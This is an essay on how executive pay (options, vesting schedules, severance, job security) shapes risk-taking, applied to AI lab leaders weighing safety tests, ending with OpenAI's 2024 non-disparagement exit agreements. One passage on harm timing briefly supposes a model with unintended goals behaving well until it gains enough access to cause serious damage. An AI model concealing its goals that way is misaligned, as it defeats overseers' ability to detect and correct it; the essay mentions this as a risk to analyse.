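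In *Does Option Compensation Increase Managerial Risk Appetite?*, Carpenter (2000) worked out what a risk-averse manager would do with an option on a portfolio the manager controls. The manager can change the portfolio's risk at any time but can't hedge the option privately. According to *Managerial Risk Incentives*, a set of NYU Stern lecture slides, the manager never aims for the portfolio to end slightly above the option's fixed price. Every result below that price pays the manager the same, so it is better to gamble on the portfolio ending either well above it or at zero.

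How much risk the manager takes therefore depends on how things are going. When the portfolio has lost most of its value, the manager has little left to protect, and volatility rises without limit as the value nears zero. When the option is safely above its fixed price, the manager may take less risk than with their own money. Shortly before the payout date, for a manager whose attitude to risk does not change with wealth, the share of the portfolio in risky assets is the share they would choose for themselves, multiplied by

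(X − P + K/a) ÷ X

where X is the portfolio's value, P the option's fixed price, K the manager's other wealth and a the fraction of the profit above P that goes to the manager. If X is 150, P is 100 and K/a is 20, the manager takes 47% of the usual risk. Doubling the number of options halves K/a to 10 and lowers the figure to 40%. Carpenter found more generally that giving the manager more options leads to lower volatility, because each extra option adds to an exposure that the manager then tries to reduce.

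Carpenter's results suggest that options are most dangerous at a lab that is falling behind, where the leader's awards are nearly worthless and a risky release might restore their value. The results also depend on the ban on hedging, because a manager who could sell the option's risk to someone else would make the portfolio as volatile as possible. Shue and Townsend (2017), in *How do Quasi-Random Option Grants Affect CEO Risk-Taking?*, likewise call the net effect of options on a risk-averse chief executive theoretically ambiguous. The evidence from real companies is mixed.

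### Why a good record does not prove good judgment

A board that chooses leaders with good records and pays them only for lasting success may still not avoid the problem. *The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2007) shows that this approach can fail badly with hedge funds, which are lightly regulated investment pools whose managers often take 2% of the money each year plus 20% of the returns above a benchmark.

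In a hypothetical example, a man named Oz, who has no investment skill, raises $100 million from investors. He sells 111 bets on an event with a 10% chance of happening that year, such as an unusually large rise in the stock market. Each bet pays the buyer $1 million if the event happens, and buyers pay a fair price of $100,000 per bet. Oz puts all the money, about $111 million, into government bonds paying 4%. Nine times in ten, the event does not happen and the fund reports a return of 15.5%. One time in ten, Oz has to pay the buyers $111 million, and the investors get back only $4.5 million.

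Oz has a 59% chance of getting through five years without a crash, and on average he earns more than $19 million in fees. His investors cannot distinguish his returns from those of a skilled manager.

An unskilled manager can use this trick to imitate any record that a skilled manager could produce. A manager making fair bets can turn $100 into $103 with probability 1/1.03, about 97%, and otherwise loses everything. If the manager repeats this every year for ten years, the chance of beating the benchmark by 3% every year is 74%. The chance falls to 39% for a margin of 10% a year, so very high returns over a long period are harder to fake than good ones.

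Foster and Young then tested three remedies. One was to pay the manager a fifth of the fund's total extra return, but only after ten years. If the benchmark doubled in that time, an unskilled manager who faked an extra 3% a year would still have a 74% chance of collecting about 14% of the fund's original size. Another was to make managers keep some of their own money in the fund. This aligns their interests more closely with those of investors, but it does not change the ratio of an unskilled manager's expected wealth to a skilled manager's.

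The last remedy was a penalty. Suppose each manager must put $10 million in escrow and loses it if the fund crashes. A manager who can beat the benchmark by 3% a year could otherwise have grown that $10 million to $13.44 million over ten years, relative to the benchmark, and so will take the job only for a fee above $3.44 million. An unskilled manager has a 74.4% chance of earning the fee and a 25.6% chance of losing the $10 million, so on average he also profits only if the fee is above $3.44 million. Any penalty large enough to deter risk-neutral unskilled managers therefore deters skilled ones too.

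The journal version of *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* (Foster and Young, 2010), published after the financial crisis, applies the result to deferred bonuses and clawback. It concludes that neither would end gaming unless investors could also see the managers' positions and strategies. No pay plan can separate skilled from unskilled managers using their returns alone.

The proof assumes that managers can buy and sell fair bets of any size, which is roughly true in financial markets. The leader of an AI lab has no such market, but cutting safety tests can produce a similar record, with a small advantage most of the time and, rarely, a disaster. Suppose each release carries a 1% chance of disaster under a careless leader and 0.1% under a careful one. The careless leader has a 90% chance of getting through ten releases without a disaster. If a board initially thought a new leader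 was equally likely to be either kind, it would need to see about 254 releases without a disaster before the odds that the leader was careful reached ten to one.

A hedge fund manager may refuse to show investors a profitable strategy, but a lab's board can demand to see test results, incident reports and the objections of the lab's own safety staff. Foster and Young's result, a strong argument against judging leaders by outcomes alone, therefore does not apply to a board that inspects the work.

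### Paying someone to prevent rare losses

A different problem arises when everyone knows a manager is capable but nobody can see how careful she is. Biais, Mariotti and colleagues (2010) derived the best contract for this situation in *Large Risks, Limited Liability, and Dynamic Moral Hazard*. Their examples include the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas refinery, after which an investigating panel found that BP's executives had not provided effective safety leadership.

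In their model, a business earns steady profits and occasionally suffers a large loss at random. Care makes a loss less likely but can't rule it out, and skimping on it saves the manager effort. She is risk-neutral, has no money of her own and can lose no more than the pay the contract has promised her. The other party to the contract, called the principal, pays for the losses and is more patient than she is. Both sides keep to the contract whatever happens.

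For the manager to take care, a loss must cost her at least

benefit from skimping ÷ increase in the chance of a loss

in future pay. If skimping is worth $1 million a year to her and raises the yearly chance of a loss by two percentage points, she must stand to lose at least $50 million. If it raises the chance by only a tenth of a percentage point, she must stand to lose $1 billion. Small changes in the odds of a disaster are therefore the hardest to control through pay. The same division explains the figure of $153 billion in the case of the early release. Dividing the $2 billion gain by 1.3%, before rounding, gives about $155 billion, of which $2 billion is the gain itself and $153 billion is what the leader would have to lose on top.

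The contract that Biais and colleagues derived works like an account of promised pay. The balance grows while there are no losses, but the manager receives nothing until it reaches a certain level, after which she draws a steady wage. When a loss occurs, the principal cuts the balance by the minimum needed to deter her from skimping on care, and stops her wage until she has gone long enough without another loss. A careful but unlucky manager takes the same cut, because nobody can tell her apart from a careless one.

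If the manager's balance gets too low, the threat of another cut no longer deters her, and the principal has to shrink the business. Suppose it takes a $50 million cut to deter her and her balance is $80 million. A loss reduces the balance to $30 million, which can't cover a second $50 million cut. The principal then shrinks the business to 60% of its size. The manager gains less by skimping on a smaller business, so the threat of a $30 million cut is enough. The business may expand again only after a long enough period without losses.

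Biais and colleagues conclude that rules on how much capital a bank must hold are not enough to prevent large losses, and that regulators should also make managers' pay depend on long track records and fall after a large loss. For an AI lab, the closest equivalent to shrinking the business would be limiting how widely it can release its models until its leaders have enough at stake. A limited release reduces what a leader can gain by skipping tests, while the leader's existing stock remains at risk. But a disaster may leave the lab no chance to impose limits afterward, so its board would have to act on near misses and failed tests.

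The contract also depends on who writes it. In the model, the principal, who could be an insurer or society at large, bears every loss in full, but a lab's shareholders bear only part. In the early-release case, a safeguard that lowered the chance of disaster by one percentage point would on average save shareholders $15 billion, and shareholders and outsiders together $115 billion. If the safeguard cost $50 billion, shareholders would have no financial reason to write a contract that rewarded the leader for using it.

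## Vesting periods and the timing of sales

In the early-release case, a risk-neutral leader who could sell half their stock before the harm appeared would accept twice the chance of disaster. How much stock a real executive can sell depends partly on vesting. Economists have been able to study vesting closely since 2006, when American regulators began requiring companies to publish details of each stock and option grant to their top executives.

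### How a coming sale changes a decision

An executive who owns $100 million of company stock might consider canceling a maintenance program. The saving would lift profits and push the share price up 3% this quarter, but equipment would later start to fail, and the price would settle 1% below where it would otherwise have been. If the executive plans to sell $10 million of stock this quarter, the cut earns them $300,000 on the sale and costs them $900,000 on the shares they keep. If $40 million of the stock is about to vest and they plan to sell it all, the cut earns them $1.2 million and costs them $600,000.

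The cut is profitable for anyone who sells more than a quarter of their holding before the price drops. Executives who value a dollar next year at less than a dollar today would make the cut even if they sold somewhat less than that.

Skipping maintenance raises the share price only if investors notice the saving before the damage. Shortening safety tests at an AI lab fits that pattern, since it brings revenue forward while investors can't see the added risk. Tail risk is worse in one respect, because neglected equipment will certainly fail but the disaster probably won't happen. The share price may therefore never correct, and the executive may never learn that the decision was bad.

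Vesting makes a sale more likely, though it does not force one. Executives usually owe tax when restricted stock vests. Many must also keep a minimum holding of vested shares, so when new shares vest, they can sell others. People with most of their wealth in one company also generally want to diversify.

### What executives do when their stock vests

Edmans, Fang and Lewellen (2016), in *Equity Vesting and Investment*, tested whether chief executives cut investment in the quarters when their stock and options vest. They used vesting dates because these mostly follow from grants made years earlier and so have little to do with the company's current prospects. Actual sales would have been misleading, because an executive who privately expects trouble may both sell stock and cut investment.

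The study covered 26,724 company quarters. When vesting equity was one standard deviation higher, the chief executive sold $140,000 more stock that quarter, 16% above the average. Research and capital spending also grew more slowly, by an annualized 0.2% of the company's assets, or about $1.8 million a year at the median company. Companies were also more likely to issue optimistic earnings forecasts in those quarters, and the chief executives' sales clustered just after the forecasts.

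The effect is real but small. One likely reason is that the average chief executive had $5.7 million of equity still to vest, compared with less than $0.8 million vesting in an average quarter, and so had much more to lose from damaging the company.

The cuts might also have benefited shareholders if executives had been wasting money. Edmans and colleagues found no sign of a wider efficiency drive, since other costs did not fall relative to sales. They also considered whether boards had timed vesting for periods when good investments would be scarce, but the result held when they counted only grants at least two years old. Still, they could see only how much a company invested and could not directly measure whether the canceled projects were worth doing.

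Share buybacks and mergers are better evidence than the investment cuts that executives were trading long-run value for a higher price now, because researchers can follow the share price afterward. Edmans, Fang and Huang (2022) report in *The Long-Term Consequences of Short-Term Incentives* that both became more likely when more equity was vesting. Their 2017 summary of an earlier draft linked a typical increase in vesting equity to returns about 0.7% higher over the half-year around a merger announcement. Returns over the next four years were about 2.5% lower in total, although the figure for the second year was not statistically significant.

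Executives also choose when to publish good news. *Strategic News Releases in Equity Vesting Months* (Edmans, Goncalves-Pinto and colleagues, 2018) found that companies put out 20% more voluntary news in months when the chief executive's equity vested. The extra news was all positive, and the share price rose only temporarily. The 2014 version reported that the chief executives sold shares soon after the announcements.

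A different kind of test became possible in 2005, when American companies had to start counting stock options as an expense, including options they had granted earlier that had not yet vested. Companies could avoid the charge on old options by letting them vest immediately, and 723 did. Ladika and Sautner (2020), in *Managerial Short-Termism and Investment*, report that this cut chief executives' incentives from unvested equity by 78%. Total investment fell by $14 million at the median company. Over the next year, the chief executives exercised 65% more options and sold most of the shares.

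Companies that rearrange their options to protect reported earnings might have cut investment anyway. Ladika and Sautner address this by using the rule's start date, which depended on when each company's financial year ended. Companies with later year-ends had to comply first and mostly sped up vesting in 2005, while similar companies with earlier year-ends mostly did so in 2006. In each group, investment fell in the year vesting sped up. This is strong evidence that shorter vesting caused the cuts, though the study covers a single unusual event.

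### Does longer pay make companies safer?

*Duration of Executive Compensation* (Gopalan, Milbourn and colleagues, 2014) introduced a measure of how long executives wait for their pay. Pay duration is the average vesting period, in years, of the parts of a pay package, weighted by their value. An executive who earns $800,000 in salary and bonus, plus $200,000 of stock that vests after a year, has a pay duration of 0.2 years.

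The pay duration of chief executives at large and mid-sized American companies averaged 1.44 years between 2006 and 2009. Olin Business School's *Establishing an Executive Pay Duration Measure* reports that Gopalan compared this with projects that typically last 5 to 10 years. Companies with shorter pay durations made more use of accounting choices that inflate current earnings. But pay duration was also longer at companies that were less risky or had recently done well, so it may not explain the difference in accounting choices.

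*Does a Long-Term Orientation Create Value?* (Flammer and Bansal, 2017) provides stronger evidence of cause and effect. It compares shareholder proposals for longer-term executive pay that narrowly passed with those that narrowly failed, drawing on 808 proposals from 1997 to 2012. Whether a proposal gets 50.1% or 49.9% of the vote is close to chance, so the two groups of companies should otherwise be alike. Passing raised the share price by 1.14% on the day of the vote. Research spending rose by about 0.4% of assets, from an average of 3.9%, and profitability improved after two years.

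Only 65 of the votes were within five percentage points of the threshold, and boards did not have to carry out the proposals that passed. The result also applies mainly to large companies with activist shareholders.

The finding most relevant to tail risk is that, after the votes passed, more of the companies' patents were either very widely cited or hardly cited at all, and more were in fields new to the company. Share prices became slightly more volatile, but the change was not statistically significant. So longer-term pay seems to have encouraged bold research. At a frontier lab, that could mean more patience for safety work, or more willingness to bet on a powerful and poorly understood system.

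Boards use vesting to control risk. *Balancing Act* (Texas A&M University, 2025) describes a study by Thomas Kubick, John Robinson and Laura Starks of more than 16,000 company-years from 1998 to 2020. Boards set longer vesting periods when a chief executive's existing holdings gained more from volatility, especially at companies exposed to extreme losses. The study did not test whether the longer periods prevented losses. When the 2016 US election reduced regulatory risk in some industries, boards in those industries shortened vesting periods. This makes sense for shareholders, who had less to fear from regulators, but lighter regulation does not make a company's products safer for the public.

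### From investment cuts to disasters

These studies measure investment, earnings and share returns, but not rare disasters, for which their samples are too small. If a company had a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe each quarter, the sample of 26,724 quarters would contain fewer than three catastrophes on average.

Some evidence covers harm to people outside the boardroom, but it concerns options rather than vesting. The American Accounting Association's *CEO Risk Taking Equity Incentives and Workplace Misconduct* studied 1,916 American companies and found 6.7% more labor and safety violations after a typical increase in the chief executive's vega, the gain from a more volatile share price. Such violations are common enough to count, and many companies survive them.

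The investment results are also hard to apply to AI labs. Most of a lab's research spending goes toward more capable models, so an executive who cut research before a sale might slow the lab down. The studies of mergers and news seem more relevant, because a major model release is also a public event that can lift the share price before anyone knows how it will turn out. In general, executives do respond to the date of a sale, but usually only modestly. Even a modest response could matter if it meant skipping a test that would have found a dangerous flaw.

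### Arguments against long vesting

Executives whose wealth is tied up in one company for longer are likely to be more cautious than shareholders want. They will probably also want higher pay to make up for the added risk, as *Managers Pay Duration and Voluntary Disclosures* points out. The public would welcome some of this caution about a possible catastrophe, but executives would also be cautious about risks that threatened only shareholders' money.

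Long vesting can also encourage short-term thinking. Executives who are fired lose their unvested stock, so those who hold a lot of it have a strong reason to produce good results quickly. *Stock Option Vesting Conditions, CEO Turnover, and Myopic Investment* (Laux, 2011) uses a mathematical model to show that longer vesting can increase this pressure for quick results when the chief executive might be replaced.

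A later sale date also prolongs the period in which an executive gains from hiding bad news. An executive who learns in January that a released model has a serious flaw, and who can't sell shares until June, has a financial reason to keep quiet for five months. Spreading sales into small amounts over many dates would reduce the gain from any one delay in disclosure, though it would also let the executive take money out sooner.

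Marinovic and Varas (2019), in *CEO Horizon, Optimal Pay Duration, and the Escalation of Short-Termism*, worked out the best contract for a manager who can manipulate results. Even though this contract defers pay, the manager still manipulates more in the final years in office. Stock that vested only after retirement might help, but fewer than 1% of the grants examined by Edmans, Fang and Lewellen vested that way.

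Competition for talent discourages longer vesting periods. *Too Much, Too Soon, for Too Long* (Chemla, Rivera and Shi, 2025) models a market in which each company's pay improves the outside offers available to executives everywhere, which weakens the threat of dismissal, and no company takes that effect on the others into account. The labs face similar pressure with their staff, and OpenAI abolished its waiting period for new employees' stock while rivals were trying to hire them. A lab that lengthened vesting when its rivals did not would find it harder to recruit.

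Shareholders may not want long vesting either. When optimists have pushed up a share price, existing owners can gain by paying managers for short-term results and then selling their shares. *Short-Termist CEO Compensation in Speculative Markets* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2021) presents evidence that companies do this.

Vesting periods are still usually fairly short. Most American public companies vest long-term awards over three years, according to Meridian's *How Longer Vesting Periods Could Reshape Equity Pay* (2025). Britain's corporate governance code has recommended since 2018 that executives wait five years before selling shares, according to a case study for REF 2021, the country's assessment of university research.

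### How long AI harms take to surface

At frontier labs, the dates when people can sell often matter more than the dates when stock vests. Staff at a private lab usually must wait for a tender offer, in which investors buy shares at a set price. A successful release just before the offer could raise that price. Anthropic's lock-up bars its founders from selling any more shares until mid-May 2027, when they can sell 29%. In the early-release case, selling that much at the higher price before the harm appeared would raise the leader's break-even probability from 9.1% to 12.8%.

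Whether these limits last long enough depends on how soon the harm occurs. Criminals could misuse a new model within days of its release. Someone using it to make a pathogen might need months or years. A model with goals its makers did not intend might behave well until it had enough access to do serious damage. If the lab had published the model, copies could stay in use long after the leaders who released it had left. The takeover of the internet that Amodei feared within 6 to 12 months would come while Anthropic's founders still held most of their stock, but they might have sold most of it before a disaster that came ten years after a release.

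Nobody knows the typical delay between a release and a disaster it causes, but a simple calculation shows how much the delay matters. The calculation assumes that a release will eventually cause a disaster that wipes out the company, and that the disaster has the same chance of striking each month until it does. The table gives the average share of a leader's original holding that is still unsold when the disaster strikes.

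| Half of such disasters strike within | Leader sells evenly over four years | Leader holds everything for five years, then sells |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 82% | More than 99% |
| 2 years | 46% | 82% |
| 5 years | 23% | 50% |
| 10 years | 13% | 29% |

A four-year vesting schedule does a fairly good job of exposing executives to losses from harms that emerge quickly, but a poor one when harms emerge slowly. Their exposure could be even lower because the share price falls only when investors connect the harm to the company, and it may take a long investigation to establish which lab's model was involved.

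Longer holding periods would keep more of the leader's money at risk. But in the early-release case, a risk-neutral leader who never sold any stock would still accept far more risk than is best for the company and outsiders combined.

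## Severance, the threat of dismissal and length of tenure

A leader whose gamble fails can lose their job as well as the value of their stock. Dismissal ends the salary, usually cancels unvested stock and makes a similar job harder to find. Annual chief executive turnover at American companies, which includes departures other than dismissals, rose from 13% in 1992–1997 to 17% in 1998–2005, according to figures in Cziraki and Xu's *CEO Job Security and Risk-Taking* (2014). Severance offsets part of the loss, and economists disagree about whether that makes managers more or less reckless.

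### Why severance could work either way

Severance reduces what a manager loses if a gamble fails. But a manager who expects to be dismissed for poor results may gamble to avoid them, and severance weakens that motive by making dismissal easier to accept.

Both effects appear in a smaller version of the early-release case, with a hired manager in place of the founder. The manager is risk-neutral, holds $50 million of vested stock and expects another $30 million in pay if she keeps her job. An early release adds 10% to her stock, or $5 million. A disaster wipes out the stock and gets her dismissed. The table gives her break-even probability of disaster, which depends on whether the board would also dismiss her for taking the time to finish the safety tests.

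| If she waits to finish the tests | No severance | $30 million after any dismissal | $30 million, but nothing after a disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| The board keeps her | 5.9% | 9.1% | 5.9% |
| The board dismisses her | 41.2% | 9.1% | 5.9% |

When the executive's job is safe, severance raises the risk she will accept, as its critics fear. But when the board would dismiss her for the delay, severance removes the pressure to take that risk. Waiting would then cost her $30 million, and without severance she would accept a 41% chance of disaster to avoid that loss.

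The contract in the last column does best in both rows. The model in *The Prevention of Excess Managerial Risk Taking*, which the CFA Institute (2013) summarizes, leads to a similar design. The company pays severance to a chief executive who delivers mediocre profits and nothing to one who fails completely.

Ordinary severance may already work a little like inside debt, because it loses value if a disaster bankrupts the company. But a dismissed manager would still collect it if the disaster hurt outsiders and left the company solvent, or if she left before anyone discovered the harm.

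Severance on this scale hardly matters to a founder with $20 billion of stock. A promise of $30 million after a disaster would raise the 9.1% break-even probability by about 0.01 percentage points.

### Tolerating early failure

*Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) argues for protecting managers who fail. In its model, a manager works for two periods and can use a familiar method with known odds of success or try a new one. If the new method fails in the first period, the company has at least learned to go back to the familiar one.

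Suppose the familiar method works 80% of the time. The new method has a 70% chance of working every time and a 30% chance of never working. Using the familiar method twice produces 1.6 successes on average. Trying the new one first, and returning to the familiar one if it fails, produces 1.64, so the company should try it. But if the manager earns $1 million per success and the board dismisses anyone who fails in the first period, the familiar method earns her $1.44 million on average and the new one only $1.4 million, so she will choose the familiar one. Because the new method is more likely to get her dismissed, severance of more than $400,000 would lead her to choose it instead.

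Manso concludes that a company that wants innovation should tolerate early failure and reward long-term success. A manager who starts badly and finishes well should earn more than one who does the reverse. Companies can arrange this with severance, some protection against dismissal, and options that take a long time to vest. He also proposes repricing options, or lowering their fixed purchase price after the share price has fallen. In the model, protection against dismissal has a drawback, because fear of dismissal also stops managers from shirking. Paying a manager extra for failing is optimal only when the new method is a radical departure.

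Florian Ederer and Manso tested the idea by having people run a simulated lemonade stand. One group earned a fixed wage and another a share of all profits. A third group earned a share of profits from only the second half of the game, so early mistakes did not reduce their pay. By the end, 80% of the third group had found the best location for the stand, against 60% of those on a fixed wage and 40% of those who shared in profits throughout, according to InformationWeek's *Pay-For-Performance Compensation Limits Innovation*. In other versions of the game, the threat of dismissal discouraged people from exploring, and a severance payment reduced that effect.

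A failed lemonade stand does no lasting damage, and in Manso's model the company always survives to use what it has learned. A canceled launch or a disappointing training run at an AI lab is a failure of that kind, unlike a release that helps someone make a pathogen. Manso's argument therefore supports protecting a leader who cancels a dangerous model, but not one whose model causes a disaster.

### Severance and bad news

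A manager who discovers a serious problem may keep quiet because she could lose her job for reporting it. Manso cites a model by Inderst and Mueller (2010) in which options combined with severance lead managers to tell the board when things are going badly.

Companies that have promised severance tend to publish bad news sooner, which is some evidence that severance encourages disclosure. But *Does Ex Ante Severance Pay Affect the Timeliness of Bad News Disclosure?* finds that the link is weaker for managers who have more to lose by leaving, whether other income or reputation. Lab leaders would lose a great deal of influence along with the job, so severance probably does little to make them more forthcoming.

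The accounting researcher Kareen Brown found that chief executives with severance agreements reported earnings more honestly, according to Brock University's *Paid to leave and paid for honesty*. They may have worried less about losing their jobs over weak results. They may also have feared losing the severance, since companies usually refuse to pay it to executives dismissed "for cause", such as for falsifying the accounts. If that fear kept them honest, the effect depends on what the contract counts as cause, and an AI lab's contract could include hiding a failed safety test.

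### Companies that promise severance

In *Ex-Ante Severance Pay Contracts and Optimal Executive Incentive Schemes*, Rau and Xu (2013) found that about 68% of the companies they examined had explicit severance terms for executives in 2004. They collected 3,688 contracts at 808 companies. They also looked at what chief executives received on leaving 198 companies. The amount promised in the contract was the only factor that consistently explained the payout, so a payment that looks like a reward for failure has usually been agreed in advance.

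Rau and Xu see severance as a supplement to options. When a company is doing badly, its options are worth little and give executives little reason to take worthwhile risks, so a board may add severance. Companies at higher risk of financial distress were more likely to offer it, and Rau and Xu report the same of companies with volatile share prices or a high chance of takeover. This makes the effects of severance hard to measure, because researchers would find more of it at risky companies even if it had no influence on anyone's decisions.

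In *Are Ex Ante CEO Severance Pay Contracts Consistent with Efficient Contracting?*, Cadman, Campbell and Klasa (2016) found that chief executives were promised more severance when they were more likely to be dismissed or had more to lose from dismissal. Larger promises also went with more risk-taking and more investment in projects that added value. Cadman and colleagues interpret this as boards using severance sensibly, to protect executives who take good risks. The same difficulty arises here, because the findings would also fit boards promising more severance to executives whose companies were risky anyway.

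Evidence from finance is less favorable. *Ex ante CEO severance pay and risk-taking in the financial services sector* (Brown, Jha and Pacharn, 2015) examined 533 contracts from 1997 to 2007. Chief executives with more severance took more risk, even after accounting for the effects of stock and options, and their companies were closer to insolvency. More severance was also associated with greater tail risk and worse loans and other assets, which Brown, Jha and Pacharn call excessive risk-taking. They describe the relation between severance and risk as causal, but boards chose these contracts, so the claim depends on how well the statistical model accounts for the boards' reasons.

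Both findings could be right. If severance encourages risk in general, the results may be good at an ordinary company and bad at a bank, where lenders and governments bear much of the loss when a risky project fails. *CEO contractual protection and debt contracting* explains that severance and fixed-term contracts worry lenders because risky projects can make a loan less likely to be repaid, and lenders gain nothing extra if the projects succeed. People exposed to AI risks are in a similar position, but they cannot charge a lab a higher interest rate to compensate for the risk.

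*Executive Pay, Innovation, and Risk‐Taking* recounts that the US Congress sided with the critics in February 2009, banning severance for senior executives at banks receiving bailout money and allowing them no incentive pay except long-term restricted stock. In the example of the hired manager, a severance ban lowers the risk she will accept if her job is safe but raises it steeply if she expects to be dismissed for being cautious.

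### Fear of dismissal

Managers who fear dismissal mostly seem to take less risk. In *Termination risk and managerial risk taking*, Chakraborty, Sheikh and Subramanian (2007) found that a 10% increase in their measure of dismissal risk was associated with 5% to 23% lower share price volatility at the median company. For chief executives who were especially likely to lose their jobs over a failed investment, the effect was large enough to cancel out the incentive to take risk from convex pay. But boards that dismiss people readily may also differ from other boards in ways that affect volatility.

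Fixed-term contracts offer a better test. A chief executive with four years left is safer from dismissal than one with four months left, partly because dismissal would cost the company more. John Mack's 2005 contract at the bank Morgan Stanley set his severance at his yearly pay multiplied by the years remaining. Based on his 2006 pay of $45 million, dismissing him would have cost more than $182 million that year, but only $45 million by 2009.

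*CEO Turnover and Volatility under Long-Term Employment Contracts* (Cziraki and Groen-Xu, 2019) uses 3,954 long-term contracts to compare the same chief executive at the same company early and late in a contract. Companies were riskier when the contract had longer to run. In the 2014 version, which Groen-Xu published under the name Xu, each year closer to the end of the contract raised the chance of departure by 21%. When that chance was one standard deviation higher, the volatility of daily returns fell by 0.17 percentage points, from an average of about 3%. Investment also fell, but borrowing did not change.

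The end date was set years in advance, so recent performance cannot explain it. A board might still have timed the contract to match its investment plans, so Cziraki and Xu predicted the length of each new contract from the length of the previous one, and got similar results. This is the strongest evidence that job security itself increases risk-taking. It does not isolate the effect of severance, because a contract with longer to run usually brings both more security and a larger payoff.

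The published paper suggests that secure executives take on long-term projects whose value fluctuates. That may be good for shareholders, and volatility barely reflects a small chance of ruin. Executives who try to protect their jobs from a rare disaster do not necessarily make the disaster less likely. Cziraki and Xu cite work by Gormley and Matsa (2011) on companies that suddenly faced a risk of very large losses. Managers at these companies responded by buying unrelated businesses with strong cash flow, which makes the company safer for its managers but does not protect people its products might hurt.

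### When fear of dismissal leads to gambling

Cziraki and Xu found no sign that companies became more volatile when their chief executives were at the highest risk of departure. Volatility should have risen then if managers commonly gambled to save their jobs.

Chevalier and Ellison found in 1997 that mutual fund managers' career concerns affected how much risk they took, and later work has described trailing managers gambling to catch up. Cziraki and Xu suggest that funds compete to be ranked near the top, while most companies only need to produce good returns for their own investors. AI labs are more like funds in this respect, since customers and investors compare every new model with its rivals. The head of a lab in fourth place may therefore gain little from a safe release that doesn't improve its rank.

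The effect of a dismissal threat also depends on what the board can see. In models by Bebchuk and Stole and by Iossa and Rey, managers whose jobs are up for review invest too much when investment makes a good impression and its costs stay hidden until after the review. An AI model launch can create the same conditions, because the board sees the new product at once but may not learn for years that it was dangerous. So the evidence that fear of dismissal makes ordinary executives cautious may not apply to someone running a lab that is behind its competitors.

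### The last years in office

The threat of dismissal works only while a leader still holds the job. Under the same assumptions as the earlier table on stock sales, if half of disasters strike within five years, a leader with five years left in the post has a 50% chance of still being there when a disaster happens, compared with 13% for a leader who plans to leave in a year.

Economists call the effect of an approaching departure on an executive's decisions the horizon problem. Dechow and Sloan (1991), in *Executive incentives and the horizon problem*, studied companies in research-heavy industries and found that chief executives spent less on research in their final years. In those years, research spending lowers current profit, which often determines the bonus, but pays off under a successor. The cuts were smaller when the chief executive owned more stock, which suggests that stock an executive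 keeps after leaving can encourage longer-term investment.

Other researchers have not consistently found this. In *Does Executive Compensation Affect Investment?*, Gibbons and Murphy (1992) found that spending on research and advertising tended to be highest in executives' final years. They had expected executives to cut investment before leaving, because many bonuses depended on accounting profits. Murphy and Zimmerman (1993) argued that poor results explain much of what happens before a chief executive leaves, since a struggling company is likely both to cut research and to replace its leader.

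Boards can also anticipate the problem. *R&D investment, Disclosure and the Horizon Problem* points out that shareholders can observe research spending, and a 2004 study by Cheng found that boards adjusted pay to prevent cuts in that spending as chief executives approached retirement. That remedy would be harder to apply to safety testing, because a lab's leader could move staff from testing to product work without changing the total research budget, and outsiders would have no figure to check.

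Share prices tend to become less volatile the longer a chief executive stays, but this does not necessarily mean that long-serving leaders are safer. Pan, Wang and Weisbach (2015), in *Learning About CEO Ability and Stock Return Volatility*, attribute the decline to investors learning about the executive's ability. When a chief executive is new, investors also use each piece of company news to judge that ability, so the share price reacts strongly. The reaction shrinks as they become more certain, with most of the learning in the early years. Volatility fell even after appointments that seemed unrelated to the previous leader's performance.

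Volatility can therefore fall over a leader's tenure even if the company's plans stay as risky as before. This also complicates the research on fixed-term contracts, because a chief executive near the end of a first contract has also become better known. Renewals help separate the effect of time remaining from that of time served, because they reset only the time remaining. Cziraki and Xu found the same pattern among executives on renewed contracts.

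### Lab leaders who are hard to dismiss

Several lab founders hold enough votes to make them difficult or impossible to dismiss, and Altman returned to OpenAI days after its board dismissed him in 2023. The studies of severance and contracts mostly concern hired executives, who differ in how easily a board can remove them but rarely have that much power. These studies apply better to people such as Alexandr Wang, who runs a lab inside Meta, a company someone else controls.

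Security of this kind gives a founder the protection that Manso recommends. A founder who wants to delay a model for six months can tell investors to wait, while a hired manager might lose her job for the same delay. But a founder who wants to release the model against advice is equally safe. The evidence suggests that more security leads to more risk-taking on average. It cannot show how a particular founder would use that security, which probably depends more on the founder's views about AI than on the contract.

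When a board cannot easily remove a leader, warnings from staff become more important. Employees may be the only people outside the leadership who know that a test failed, and their own pay affects whether they tell anyone.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement that barred them from ever criticizing the company. Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed the terms in a report that Willison (2024) quotes. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, which was likely worth millions of dollars. Acknowledging that the agreement existed would also break it. Two departing employees had seven days to decide whether to sign, according to documents that Vox obtained later.

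A California employment lawyer told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual", as Business Insider reported. Under the clause, people would have lost money for describing a danger, whereas a clawback should penalize people for causing one.

Former employees are normally the freest to criticize a company, because they no longer have a salary to lose and have already given up their unvested stock. The agreement gave OpenAI power over them when it would otherwise have had the least.

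If a former employee has $3 million of vested equity and thinks there is a 10% chance that the company would enforce the clause, their expected loss from going public is $300,000. A useful warning might benefit millions of people, but the person who gives it bears the whole cost. Many people would keep quiet even if they were fairly sure the company was bluffing.

The secrecy of the agreement made this worse. Outsiders who saw safety researchers leave without complaint could have concluded that the researchers had no complaints. If outsiders had known about the agreement, they could at least have given that silence less weight.

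OpenAI maintained that it had never taken back anyone's vested equity, but the threat of doing so could have kept people quiet without being carried out.

### How OpenAI withdrew the clause

Altman apologized on X the day after Vox's first report, and wrote that he "did not know this was happening". The following Wednesday, Vox published leaked documents that cast doubt on his claim. Gizmodo reported that Altman and other senior executives had signed papers that gave the company power over former employees' equity. Business Insider dates one of them, a set of incorporation documents with Altman's signature, to April 10, 2023. The signature does not prove that he had read or remembered the provision. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Anthropic, later accused Altman of lying to employees about how much he knew. Markov made the accusation in a court declaration supporting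 Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, according to Fortune (2025).

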